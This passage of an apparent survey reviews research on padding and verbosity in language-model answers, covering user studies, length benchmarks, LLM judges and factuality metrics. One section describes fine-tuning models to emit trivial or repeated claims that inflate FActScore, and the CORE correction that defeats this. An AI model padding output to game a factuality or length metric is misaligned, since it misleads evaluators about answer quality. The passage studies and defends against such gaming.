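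For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Long explanations made participants more confident than short ones did, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length made a difference as if it made none. Short explanations made them more confident than the nine-word version did, with a Bayes factor above 100. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that a participant rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. The chance was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for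 the nine-word version, and the statistical test favoured no real difference by about four to one.

The long explanations included reasons that the short ones left out, and those reasons might have helped someone who wanted to learn physics. The experiment therefore shows an effect of length rather than of empty text. Still, the extra words raised participants' confidence without helping with the one judgement they had to make. Most participants had little specialist knowledge, and on the multiple-choice questions they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. An expert might have used a longer explanation to find the mistake in it.

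How an explanation expressed doubt also strongly affected people's confidence. "I am not sure" lowered it, and "I am somewhat sure" lowered it less. When Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, people's confidence tracked accuracy better. A few words of well-founded doubt helped with this more than another 80 words of explanation.

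People seem to accept a reason with no information in it when the request is small. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60 per cent of people agreed to a bare request and 94 per cent agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a copying machine could say, 93 per cent agreed. With 20 pages, 24 per cent agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42 per cent agreed when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush.

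The result has also held up poorly. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three further studies at copying machines and one with students. In the first, with 82 people, people were less likely to comply when the reason was something the experimenter could control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it was something like feeling ill. They were evidently listening to the reasons, and Folkes's attempts to reproduce the original pattern failed. The 1978 article nevertheless has 1,514 citations, including recent ones that mention no doubts, according to the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The original result is poor support for the idea that readers of chatbots don't notice empty reasons. Steyvers's experiment is better evidence of a related problem, because it used model answers and asked people directly how much they trusted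 them.

### Time, effort and satisfaction

Few studies directly measure how much reading time padding adds, though it seems obvious that it adds some. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compares human texts with versions rewritten by language models, using a trained model to predict how long people would take to read them. On average, the rewrites were predicted to take 115.6 seconds and the originals 117.1. The rewrites were shorter but were predicted to take slightly longer per word, at 233.4 milliseconds against 229.9. These differences are small, and nobody timed actual readers. Rewriting an existing text also gives a model less opportunity to pad than answering a question does.

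Predictable text isn't always quick to read. Kravtchenko and Demberg describe an experiment by Hannah Rohde and colleagues in which readers first learned that a cousin never does things the way one would expect. They then read "shovel" faster than "knife" as the tool she used to chop carrots, because they expected something unusual.

Several papers link excess text to mental effort, but mostly by citing earlier research. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) cites work in which too much information, even correct information, makes decisions less efficient because people have to hold it in mind while they sort out what they need. Borisov and colleagues cite studies in which users preferred short answers for simple tasks and felt more positive about chatbots that demanded less effort. Neither paper tests the effect of removing only the padding from an answer.

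Redundancy may not make readers less satisfied. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compares model answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify circuits, with the answers the original askers accepted. The evaluation rated 65.7 per cent of the model answers as redundant, against 4.4 per cent of the accepted ones. Nearly half of the model answers also left out something that the accepted answer covered. Yet the model's answer was rated more readable for 58.3 per cent of the questions, and the accepted answer for only 35.1 per cent. The background and summaries may have made the model's answers easier to follow, or the formatting and smoother prose may have, but the answers differed in too many ways for the comparison to separate these explanations.

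### Which redundancy helps which reader

Walker's simulations come closest to testing when a redundant remark is worth making. She programmed pairs of agents to agree on how to furnish a two-room house, and gave them small, medium or large working memories. Some agents left out everything their partner already knew. Others stated the known reason for each proposal, or repeated the facts their partner needed to draw a conclusion.

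Walker expected the agents with the smallest memories to benefit most from reminders. In the basic task, reminders of the reasons for a plan didn't help these agents, because they pushed more useful facts out of memory. The clearest benefits appeared when the two agents had to agree on their reasons as well as on the plan, and these benefits lasted even when every message took a lot of effort. Walker built the agents to imitate some limits of human memory, but they are still programs, and they couldn't reread a message as a chatbot user can. The simulations make it plausible, though not certain, that padding is worst for readers who can keep the least in mind.

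A summary is most likely to help someone who has read a long argument or is deciding whether to read it. Like the oyster review, it can turn scattered details into a judgement the reader hadn't yet formed. A three-sentence reply has no scattered details to collect, and the reader still has to check whether a summary at the end contains anything new.

A repeated warning is useful when the danger comes long after the first mention. A guide to installing an operating system might tell users at the start to back up the disk. Repeating this just before the step that erases the disk helps users who have forgotten it or skipped straight to that step. An exclamation mark may also help, since Kravtchenko and Demberg's results suggest that it makes readers look for something unusual. Repeating the warning after every step would be padding, and would not show which step is dangerous.

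Walker suggests deciding whether to spell out a step by considering how hard the inference is, how important it is, and how necessary it is that both sides have made it. Harry's "1500 a year" took one multiplication, but the caller's decision depended on it. Even an engineer who could do every step unaided may want to see them all before signing off a calculation, because an error could show in any of them.

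## Measuring length beyond a sufficient answer

Whether an extra sentence helps depends on the reader, but for some questions the same short answer would satisfy nearly everyone, such as a name for the question of who wrote *1984*. When researchers can write down that short answer, they can measure how much longer the model's answer is. Otherwise, they can shorten the model's own answer and see how much is left, or mark the parts that answer the question.

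### Writing down the shortest answer

Borisov and colleagues took the first route with YapBench, a benchmark of 304 English prompts in three categories. Sixty are unclear or nearly empty, such as ":):):)" or "fix this", and need only a brief acknowledgement or a request to clarify. Another 126 need only a single fact. The remaining 118 need only one line of code or one command, such as the one that counts the lines in a file.

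Each prompt comes with a baseline, a minimal sufficient answer that the researchers cut until removing anything more would make it wrong or unclear. When several short answers were correct, they chose the most common one. They rewrote or dropped prompts that reviewers kept disagreeing about. The review was internal, and the researchers acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

If the model's answer has $L$ characters and the baseline has $B$, then

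$$\mathrm{YapScore}=\max(0,\ L-B)$$

For "Who wrote 1984?" the baseline is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters including the space. "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25 characters, so it scores 12 for the excess. "You asked who wrote 1984. The author of 1984 was George Orwell." has 63 and scores 50 without adding any information. "George Orwell wrote the novel 1984, which he published in 1949." also scores 50, although it adds a date. The wrong answer "H. G. Wells" and the non-answer "It depends" are both shorter than the baseline, so they score zero, the best possible score. Borisov and colleagues don't check whether answers are correct, because they consider the factual and coding questions trivial for practically any assistant.

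They count characters because different models split text into tokens differently, and they leave out formatting symbols and hidden reasoning. When the whole prompt was "1", Olmo 3.1 32B Think produced several hundred words of reasoning and then replied, "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" Only the reply counts. (A companion measure, YapTax, converts extra tokens into dollars at each model's price, again without the reasoning.)

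A model's result for a category is its median score, which a few very long replies barely affect. The YapIndex is the average of the three medians, so the factual category, which has the most prompts, doesn't count for more than the others. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo has medians of 18, 36 and 14, which average 22.7.

### Results for 76 models

That was the lowest index among the 76 models in the published results, which run to the end of 2025. The highest was about 63 times as large. These six models show how differently the excess can be distributed:

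| Model | YapIndex | Unclear input | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 98 | 27 | 263 | 4 |
| gpt-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| gpt-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| glm-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 have almost the same index but nearly opposite patterns. GPT-5 typically added fewer than nine characters to a factual answer but wrote at length when the prompt was unclear. Grok wrote at length on factual questions but added little when the prompt was unclear. The fourth column is therefore more useful than the index for choosing a model to answer quick factual questions.

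Borisov and colleagues also found that the index rose slightly with release date across the 57 models whose dates they had ($r=0.21$). Release date accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between these models, and with so few of them the correlation could easily be chance. Switching on reasoning had no consistent effect. The index fell from 426 to 215 for DeepSeek V3.2, rose from 267 to 800 for Qwen Plus, and hardly changed for GPT-5.2. Borisov and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for newer models, but the published figures can't show whether the models of 2026 are any terser.

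### Shortening the model's own answer

Baselines are practical only where people can agree on the shortest answer. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, avoid writing them by having a language model compress each answer in three ways. It paraphrases the answer in a summary, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every word it considers unnecessary. A language model then checks whether each version keeps the original meaning and all the named entities, such as places and dates. The score is the average share of the original length that the three versions keep:

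$$\mathrm{ConCISE}=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{|A_{\mathrm{summary}}|}{|A|}+\frac{|A_{\mathrm{extract}}|}{|A|}+\frac{|A_{\mathrm{pruned}}|}{|A|}\right)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of words in the answer. An answer that nobody could shorten scores 1. (The paper's text describes the quantities on top as the number of words removed, which would turn the scale upside down. The reading given here is the one that fits its results.)

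For the 47-word museum reply that opened the first section, a strict checker would require the extract to keep Monday, Tuesday and Sunday. The extract might then be the 13-word "No, it is closed on Mondays. It is open from Tuesday to Sunday." With a ten-word summary and a seven-word pruned version, the score is 30/141, or 0.21, which correctly marks the reply as very wordy. But the extract still contains the opening days that the user had supplied, because the method compares each version with the model's answer and takes little account of what the user already knew. The same check would also keep "The building dates from 1911", since 1911 is a date.

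To test ConCISE, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write a padded version of each, with repetition and filler but no new facts. Three people rated the answers for conciseness from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between ConCISE scores and their ratings was 0.63 when GPT-4o compressed the answers and 0.47 when Mistral Large 2 did, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When people chose the more concise of two answers, ConCISE scores matched their choice 90 to 94 per cent of the time.

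Those figures are good, but the test was easy. GPT-4o was told to make the padded versions notably longer, so a program that always chose the shorter answer might have done just as well. The paper doesn't report a plain word count for comparison. Answers in ordinary use also contain text that looks removable but isn't. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at a bank, mention the disclosures that financial regulators require.

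### What the extra text consists of

Neither measure shows what kind of text makes an answer long. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) started from a similar comparison of lengths. They asked 12 models mostly factual questions from five datasets and compared the models' answers with the datasets' reference answers, most of which were written by people. On questions about tweets, the reference answers averaged four tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo's averaged 13 and Phi-3-mini's averaged 1,672.

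They then read 300 responses and worked out six categories of content. Two of the researchers marked these categories passage by passage in another 500 responses from ten of the models.

| Category | What it covers | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | The direct answer, right or wrong | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Context, such as Paris being a centre of art when the question was only which city is France's capital | 21% |
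| Irrelevant information | Text unrelated to the question, including invented material and repeating patterns | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The steps that lead to the answer | 11.5% |
| Conversational additions | "I hope that helps!" and offers of further help | 5.2% |
| Redundant information | Summaries and rewordings of what the response has already stated | About 2%, by subtraction |

Most of the text outside the minimal answer is not empty by definition. Additional information and explanations make up nearly a third of the total.

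The share for redundancy may be small partly because the researchers set a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already produced. The two annotators also disagreed most on this category, which makes its share less reliable. Irrelevant text came largely from small models that failed to stop. One response converts a time from American to Australian zones, then moves on to the end of summer time, the weather across North America and Halloween. Current assistants seldom do that, so the shares describe these models in 2025 better than they describe chatbots in general.

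The minimal answer didn't come first in about 19 per cent of the responses, so cutting answers off early would not isolate the useful part.

### Answers thousands of tokens long

YapBench uses medians to limit the influence of the longest outputs, but these can matter most to whoever pays for the computing. *BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measures them with nine types of prompt that tend to produce very long responses. Some specify a length, such as 1,200 trivia questions about space in a single response. Others ask for a poem without end, the full text of a historical pamphlet, or the numbers from 1 to 10,000 written out as words.

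The researchers ran 100 prompts of each type four times on each of nine models and stopped every output at 5,000 tokens. They recorded how often outputs passed 1,000 tokens, passed 3,000 tokens and reached the limit, and they call the last of these the cap-saturation rate. Outputs reached the limit most often when prompts demanded a length or used token-heavy material, such as written-out numbers. Some models produced an apology that the task was too long and a promise of a short version, followed by several thousand tokens.

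Most of the long output that BenchOverflow measures isn't padding. A user who asks for 1,200 trivia questions and gets them has what they asked for, however many tokens it took. BenchOverflow measures whether a model limits its output, so a model could score badly without writing any empty sentences.

The comparison set of ordinary prompts is more relevant to padding, because Feiglin and colleagues also had an LLM judge rate each answer as full, partial or missing. Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens and answered 90.2 per cent of the prompts fully. GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens and reached 93.2 per cent, so it used about six times as many tokens for three more percentage points. The token counts for these models came from their providers, however, and may include hidden reasoning that no user read. (Adding a reminder to be concise cut lengths sharply and, for most of the models, made full answers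 rarer.)

### Asking a judge about padding

In the ConCISE experiment, the simpler method of asking a language model to judge padding directly failed badly. When Ghafari and colleagues asked a GPT model to score conciseness from 0 to 10, its scores had a correlation of −0.11 with human ratings, which is indistinguishable from no correlation. When they asked it to choose the more concise of two answers, it agreed with people 39 per cent of the time, whereas guessing would give about 50 per cent. The prompt defined conciseness, so a missing definition doesn't explain the failure. The same kind of model did much better when it wrote a shorter version of the answer and a formula calculated the score.

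Sorting passages by type was also hard. Poddar and colleagues gave GPT-4o a detailed description of their six categories, and its labels matched the human ones with an average F1 score of 0.39. (F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that are found, and a perfect score is 1.) The two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.76 on a similar measure. GPT-4o often confused redundant text with irrelevant text and with reasoning.

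A more detailed rubric may help, though the evidence is limited. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a version of the open model GPT-OSS-20B rated verbosity from 0 to 4, and another model rewrote the rater's rubric after each round of ten examples. The first prompt was about helpfulness rather than verbosity, and only one rating matched the reference. After four rewrites, five matched. But most of the reference ratings were 2, so a judge that always answered 2 would apparently have done better.

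The judge kept giving high verbosity ratings to long but useful answers. One answer to a question about a chemical symbol included some facts about silicon, and the judge gave it a 3 where the reference was 2. Rewrites of the rubric specified that length alone is not verbosity, then that new information never is. The judge still rated long answers too high, and the final version forbade a 3 or 4 unless the judge could find at least two places that stated the same thing. This rule is much easier to apply, but it treats only repetition as padding, so an empty sentence such as "Opening hours can depend on many factors" would pass.

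Another solution is to give verbosity no credit instead of rating it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs the judge to give no credit for length, headings or the number of examples in themselves. Extra content can raise a score only if it is correct, relevant and not redundant, and clearly helps to meet the criterion. A short answer that meets the criterion loses no points for being short. This removes a reason to pad if the judge can tell which additions are redundant, but GPT-4o's trouble with the six categories suggests that judges often can't.

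### Excess that informs

All these measures can detect text that the user didn't ask for, but only part of that text is empty. One of YapBench's factual questions asks for the largest planet in the solar system, and the baseline answer is "Jupiter". GPT-3.5 Turbo replied with that one word. Gemini 3 Pro added that Jupiter has more than twice the mass of all the other planets combined and could hold about 1,300 Earths. DeepSeek V3.2 mentioned the Great Red Spot, a centuries-old storm, and ended by calling Jupiter the king of the planets in volume and mass, which largely repeats the answer.

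That last sentence is redundant. The sentence about the storm informs anyone who hadn't heard of it, but YapScore counts every character of both sentences as excess. Borisov and colleagues designed it to measure departures from the shortest sufficient answer, so a high score isn't evidence that an answer is empty.

The excess text sometimes makes the short answer believable. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that scientists define deserts by how little rain or snow they get. Without that explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might take "Antarctica" for a mistake. The list of the three largest deserts at the end of the reply is less necessary.

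The excess can also be false. When asked to name the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then falsely added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, is larger. A length measure counts that sentence the same as any other text of about 100 characters, and an editor cutting only repetition would leave it in.

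## Measuring the information in claims

A measure that separates empty sentences from useful ones has to depend on their content. The simplest approach is to look for repeated words and phrases. A program can count them, or compress the text with software such as gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. A more repetitive text shrinks more when compressed.

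### Repeated wording

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, examined the output of a system that uses language models to extract information from 167,034 patient histories. The output includes medication lists, questions with answers, and a summary for each patient, and developers can train other clinical models on it. Lazem and Teahan traced each of the output's 2.51 billion tokens to an origin.

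| Origin | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Patient histories, counted once, and generated text that occurs once | 10.9% |
| Further copies of the patient histories | 67.5% |
| Generated text that repeats other generated text | 11.9% |
| Identifiers and similar labels | 9.7% |

The copies and repeats together make 79.4 per cent of the output redundant, but most of this comes from the way the system stores its results. It attaches text from the patient's history to every item it extracts, so a history appears on average 42.8 times in one patient's records. In one typical item, two copies of the history took up 72 per cent of the text and the extracted fact took up 0.3 per cent. No model wrote those copies. The repeated generated text tells more about how models write, and it makes up 64 per cent of the free text that the model did generate. (People copy too. Searle, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021),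 in *Estimating Redundancy in Clinical Text*, note that clinicians often start a new document by duplicating an old one.)

Lazem and Teahan trained a clinical model on the full output and on a version without the duplicates, using the same number of tokens each time. The model trained without duplicates was better at recognising disease names, with F1 scores of 0.701 against 0.672 on one test and 0.617 against 0.603 on another.

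Compression and tracing gave largely the same result for the output as a whole, but not for the summaries. These contained almost no duplicated text, yet compression still shrank them by 81 per cent because summaries of different patients use similar phrases. A stock phrase can still be informative. For example, "No known drug allergies" appears in many medical records, and an anaesthetist needs to read it every time.

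Paraphrase causes the opposite error, because a repeated claim can be counted as unique. Lazem and Teahan searched a sample of the generated text for near-duplicates, passages whose wording overlapped by more than 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This lowered the share of unique passages only from 57.8 to 56.3 per cent, and they concluded that most of the repetition was word for word. But their search could find only passages with similar wording. "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "On Mondays the museum does not open" share four of their nine different words, an overlap of 0.44, so the search would count both as unique.

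### How trivial claims raise a fact-checking score

To recognise a paraphrase, a program has to compare what two sentences claim. Automatic fact-checkers already work with claims. FActScore, a widely used metric from 2023, uses a language model to split a text into subclaims, small statements that can be checked separately, and compares each one with Wikipedia. It reports factual precision, the share of subclaims that Wikipedia supports.

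Padding can raise a text's factual precision, the share of its subclaims that are correct. If half of a biography's 20 subclaims are wrong, its factual precision is 50 per cent. Adding 20 statements such as "She exists" raises it to 75 per cent, with 30 correct subclaims out of 40, although the 10 errors remain. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating ten times that he is human.

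They tested whether a model could learn to do this. For five people, they wrote one biography made of trivial statements and another that repeated easy facts. They used these as examples to generate many more, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much older GPT-2 to produce such texts when given an ordinary request for a biography. The trivial biographies contained sentences such as "Song Kang has a name", and the repetitive ones reworded a single fact up to about 20 times.

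Mistral's normal biographies had a factual precision of 54.0 per cent. After tuning, its trivial biographies scored 83.0 per cent and its repetitive ones 78.0 per cent. GPT-2 scored 82.2 per cent with trivial statements, far above Mistral's normal score, although it contains much less information about the people described. Its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4 per cent, probably because a model must be able to produce at least one correct fact about someone before it can repeat that fact.

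### Selecting the informative subclaims

Jiang and colleagues propose CORE, a correction that comes between splitting a text into subclaims and checking the facts. It gives each subclaim a weight, compares the subclaims in pairs, and passes on only the set with the greatest total weight in which no pair is redundant. Any metric that splits a text into subclaims can use it.

The weight depends on how surprising a subclaim would be about any subject of the same type. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues list nine statements that they treat as true of everyone, including "is a person", "breathes", "exists" and "has some abilities". If $H$ is this list, the weight of a subclaim $c$ is

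$$w(c)=\min_{h\in H}\big(-\log p(c\mid h)\big)-\varepsilon$$

Here $p(c\mid h)$ is the probability of the subclaim given one statement from the list. Taking the minimum selects the listed statement that makes the subclaim most likely. The small deduction $\varepsilon$ gives nearly certain subclaims a negative weight, so including them would lower the total. A separate classifier also helps exclude subclaims that follow from the list.

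The probabilities come from a model trained to estimate how likely one statement is if another is true. Jiang and colleagues did not derive them from how often words occur together in text, partly because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Few biographers mention that their subject breathes, so such a method could make this fact seem unusual.

Each subclaim has a variable $x_i$, which is 1 if CORE selects it and 0 if not. CORE then solves

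$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_i w_i x_i\quad\text{with}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ if either of } i,j \text{ entails the other}$$

The condition prevents the selection of two subclaims when one follows from the other. Paraphrases entail each other, so only one version can remain. Another condition requires a set share of the selected subclaims to follow from the sentences they came from, because the model that splits the text sometimes changes its meaning.

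The example below uses invented probabilities and an invented biography of a politician who stood in an election in 1998 and lost. The weights use natural logarithms and leave out $\varepsilon$.

| Subclaim | Probability | Weight | Supported by the source | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a person | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | No |
| She stood in the 1998 election | 0.005 | 5.30 | Yes | No |
| She won the 1998 election | 0.001 | 6.91 | No | Yes |
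| She was the victor in the 1998 election | 0.001 | 6.91 | No | No |
| She was born in Oslo | 0.01 | 4.61 | Yes | Yes |

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the weight of "She is a person" becomes negative, so CORE drops it. Only one of the three subclaims about the election can stay, because anyone who won it must have stood in it, and "won" and "was the victor" mean the same. Her victory and birthplace have a combined weight of 11.5, compared with 9.9 for her candidacy and birthplace, so CORE selects the victory. The two versions of the victory have equal weight, and either would give the same result. Factual precision is three out of five (60 per cent) before selection and one out of two (50 per cent) after it.

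The weights also affect how finely CORE divides a claim. If every subclaim had the same weight, CORE would select as many small pieces as possible. With weights based on surprisal, it keeps a combined claim whenever that claim is less probable than its parts would be if they were independent. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, someone who doesn't know how a coin landed claims both heads and tails, and one of the two claims is right. The combined claim that it landed both ways is practically impossible, so it has a huge weight and CORE selects it, which makes the score 0 instead of 50 per cent.

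CORE uses the weights only to select claims, and then counts every selected claim equally. The politician's birthplace counts as much as her supposed victory, and a biography consisting of one true, unusual sentence would score 100 per cent. CORE therefore measures how accurate the informative part of a text is, but not how much information the text contains.

### What the correction changed

Jiang and colleagues applied CORE to several metrics and topics. The table gives Mistral's factual precision (%) before and after the correction. The SAFE metric checks subclaims with web searches.

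| Topic and metric | Normal text | Trivial text | Repetitive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

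In every row, normal text has the lowest score before the correction and the highest after it. The correction cut the FActScore of GPT-2's trivial biographies from 82.2 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Padding raised scores less on topics where the model was already accurate. Trivial text added 29 points for biographies, seven for culture and entertainment, and almost none for medicine.

Jiang and colleagues also combined errors with padding by falsifying about half of the supported subclaims in normal biographies and adding sentences from the tuned models. In one set of these tests, fewer than ten added sentences raised the falsified biographies above the originals on FActScore. With CORE, the falsified versions never scored higher than the originals.

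These tests show that CORE ranks deliberately padded text correctly. They are weaker evidence about ordinary answers, because the researchers did not ask people which subclaims should count. Scores for normal medical answers fell by 12 points, which could mean that easy claims had inflated them or that CORE discarded some correct medical information. The tests also do not show how often a model trained to raise its factual precision would start padding on its own.

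### Coverage and importance in other metrics

Other metrics also require coverage. VeriScore, published in the same year as CORE, combines precision with the number of supported claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains that the target, $K$, is the median number of supported claims in model answers on the same topic. This penalizes a one-sentence biography, but trivial claims still count toward the target. If $K$ is 20, a text of 20 supported subclaims gets full marks whether they describe a career or say that the subject can breathe, move and be seen.

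VeriScore leaves out some padding because, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025), it extracts only verifiable claims, whereas FActScore and SAFE try to check every claim. It would probably leave out "Planning ahead is always a good idea", but it would probably still extract "She is a person", which is easy to verify.

*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a metric's score also depends on how many parts it divides a claim into. One model might treat "She was born in Oslo in May 1950" as a single subclaim and another might split it into three, so the same true sentence could count once or three times.

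Filters like CORE do not seem to have become standard. *ElementCheck* (August 2026) compared its own method with SAFE, VeriScore, VeriFastScore and a faster metric called FaStFact. Its short descriptions of these four mention no filter for trivial or repeated claims. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that factuality metrics still treat an answer as a flat list of separate facts, with at most one addition, such as the order of events or the importance of each fact.

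Importance is the addition most relevant to padding. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a one-paragraph answer to each of 6,733 questions, then make two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important piece of information and one with that information wrong. In the first version, an answer to "How many planets are there?" might still list the planets but omit the number eight.

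FActScore was almost the same when answers lacked the key fact. For questions with a single correct answer, the original answers averaged 82.6 per cent and those without the key fact averaged 82.8. Answers with a wrong key fact scored 76.6 per cent. Their scores were lower at the beginning, where the wrong answer usually was, and the average rose as correct background information followed.

Wanner and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o label each subclaim as vital, okay or less important for the question. On average, about ten of the 22 subclaims in the original answers to single-answer questions were less important and only four were vital. Precision among the vital subclaims fell from 72.8 per cent to 48.7 per cent when the key fact was wrong. To detect missing facts, they compared the answers with a list of vital points drawn from reference documents. The answers covered 52.4 per cent of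 these points before the key fact was removed and 27.5 per cent afterwards.

The labels also have limits. Even the original answers covered little more than half of the vital points, so GPT-4o may have labeled too many points vital. For open-ended requests such as biographies, Wanner and colleagues note that nobody has established whether someone's occupation is more important than their birthplace. They also leave open how much each level of importance should count. Labeling doesn't remove duplicates, so an answer that gave the number of planets three times could contain three vital subclaims.

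### What experienced editors mark as empty

Readers object to more than trivial and repeated claims. "Slop" is a popular word for poor text that seems to come from a language model. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people, mostly language researchers and writers, what they meant by the word, and sorted the replies into seven categories. Three professional copy-editors then marked passages that fit these categories in news articles and in short answers to search queries, some written by people and others by models.

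The table shows how well the three agreed on whether a text contained each problem. The statistic, Gwet's AC1, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Category | What the editors looked for | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Many words with little information, or statements that would fit almost any context | 0.55 |
| Relevance | Text that does not help with the question or task | 0.24 |
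| Factuality | False, invented or misleading claims | 0.75 |
| Bias | One-sided claims, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.73 |
| Structure | Repetition and formulaic patterns | 0.15 |
| Coherence | Text that is poorly organised or hard to follow | 0.51 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy, needlessly complex or badly pitched language | 0.24 |

Agreement on density varied widely between pairs of editors, which the average doesn't show. Two editors had an agreement of 0.94, mainly because both rarely marked density as a problem. Their agreement with the third editor was 0.23 and 0.30. The third editor marked about ten passages per text, while the others marked about five and three.

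Before marking any passages, the editors decided whether each text was slop overall. They hardly agreed on this, although the passages they marked in news articles overlapped considerably. Relevance, density and tone were the categories most strongly associated with an editor calling a text slop.

GPT-5 was a poor substitute for the editors. When Shaib and colleagues gave it only the instructions for density, it found a problem in every news article they tested, whereas people had found one in 32 per cent of them. Only about a quarter of the text it marked for density matched what the editors had marked.

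### Counting ideas

Shaib and colleagues also tried two automatic measures of density. One is idea density, which earlier researchers developed to estimate how many ideas a text expresses per word. It is the number of verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions, adjusted for certain common sequences, divided by the total number of words. A higher score is supposed to mean more information.

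Idea density counts words by their part of speech, so it can rank a vague sentence well above a useful one. "The museum closes at four from November to March" could save someone a wasted trip, but only four of its nine words count (one verb and three prepositions), so its idea density before the adjustments is 0.44. "Opening hours often vary widely and depend on many different factors" scores 0.73 because eight of its 11 words count.

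### Whether unpredictable text is dense or empty

The other measure is token entropy, which describes how uncertain a language model is about the next token. If the model gives each possible token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

$$-\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

Entropy is the surprisal a model expects, on average, from the next token. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy, and a choice among 1,024 has ten. Shaib and colleagues calculated entropy with GPT-2 and averaged it over each text. They take a higher average as a sign of lower information density.

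Other researchers instead treat unpredictability as a sign of more information. CORE gives more weight to surprising claims, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel assign more information to less probable ones. Lazem and Teahan describe text that is harder to compress as carrying more information. One of their compressors works somewhat like a language model, predicting what comes next from the preceding context.

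A language model can be uncertain about the next word in both vague and informative writing. Nearly anything could follow the vague phrase "Opening hours can depend on many factors, such as". "Get off the tram at" could also continue with dozens of names, but the name is what the passenger needs. Predictable words can also be empty, as when "I hope this" continues, as it very likely will, with "helps".

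Part of the disagreement comes from treating uncertainty about wording as uncertainty about facts. A model may be unsure whether the next word will be "closed" or "shut", although both would tell the reader the same thing. A sentence can also be unusual to write but state an obvious fact, such as "She draws breath". CORE avoids some of this confusion by estimating the probability of a claim rather than the probability of its wording.

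Unpredictability does not reliably indicate either information or emptiness. Words drawn at random from a list of 50,000 have a surprisal of 15.6 bits each and are hard to compress, but they tell the reader nothing. One sentence repeated for pages is also uninformative, although a model soon predicts every word of it. Measures like these can help compare similar texts, but a developer would have to exclude random and repetitive text by other means.

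The automatic measures did little to identify slop. Shaib and colleagues combined these and other measures in simple statistical models, and the best model used only features of sentence structure. Given one text that editors had called slop and one they had not, it scored the first higher 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Wrong inferences, irrelevant facts and the assumed reader

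CORE uses a classifier to determine whether one subclaim entails another. If the classifier misses that "won" and "was the victor" mean the same, CORE may count the victory twice. If it wrongly labels being born in Oslo as entailing being Norwegian, CORE drops one of two separate facts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE works only as well as its entailment models. They compared three of these models on normal biographies, and the resulting scores had correlations of 0.98 or above. That is reassuring, but the three models' training data overlapped, so they may make the same mistakes.

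A more accurate entailment classifier would not help with mathematics. Every true statement of arithmetic follows from every other, so with an ideal classifier CORE would keep only one line of a calculation.

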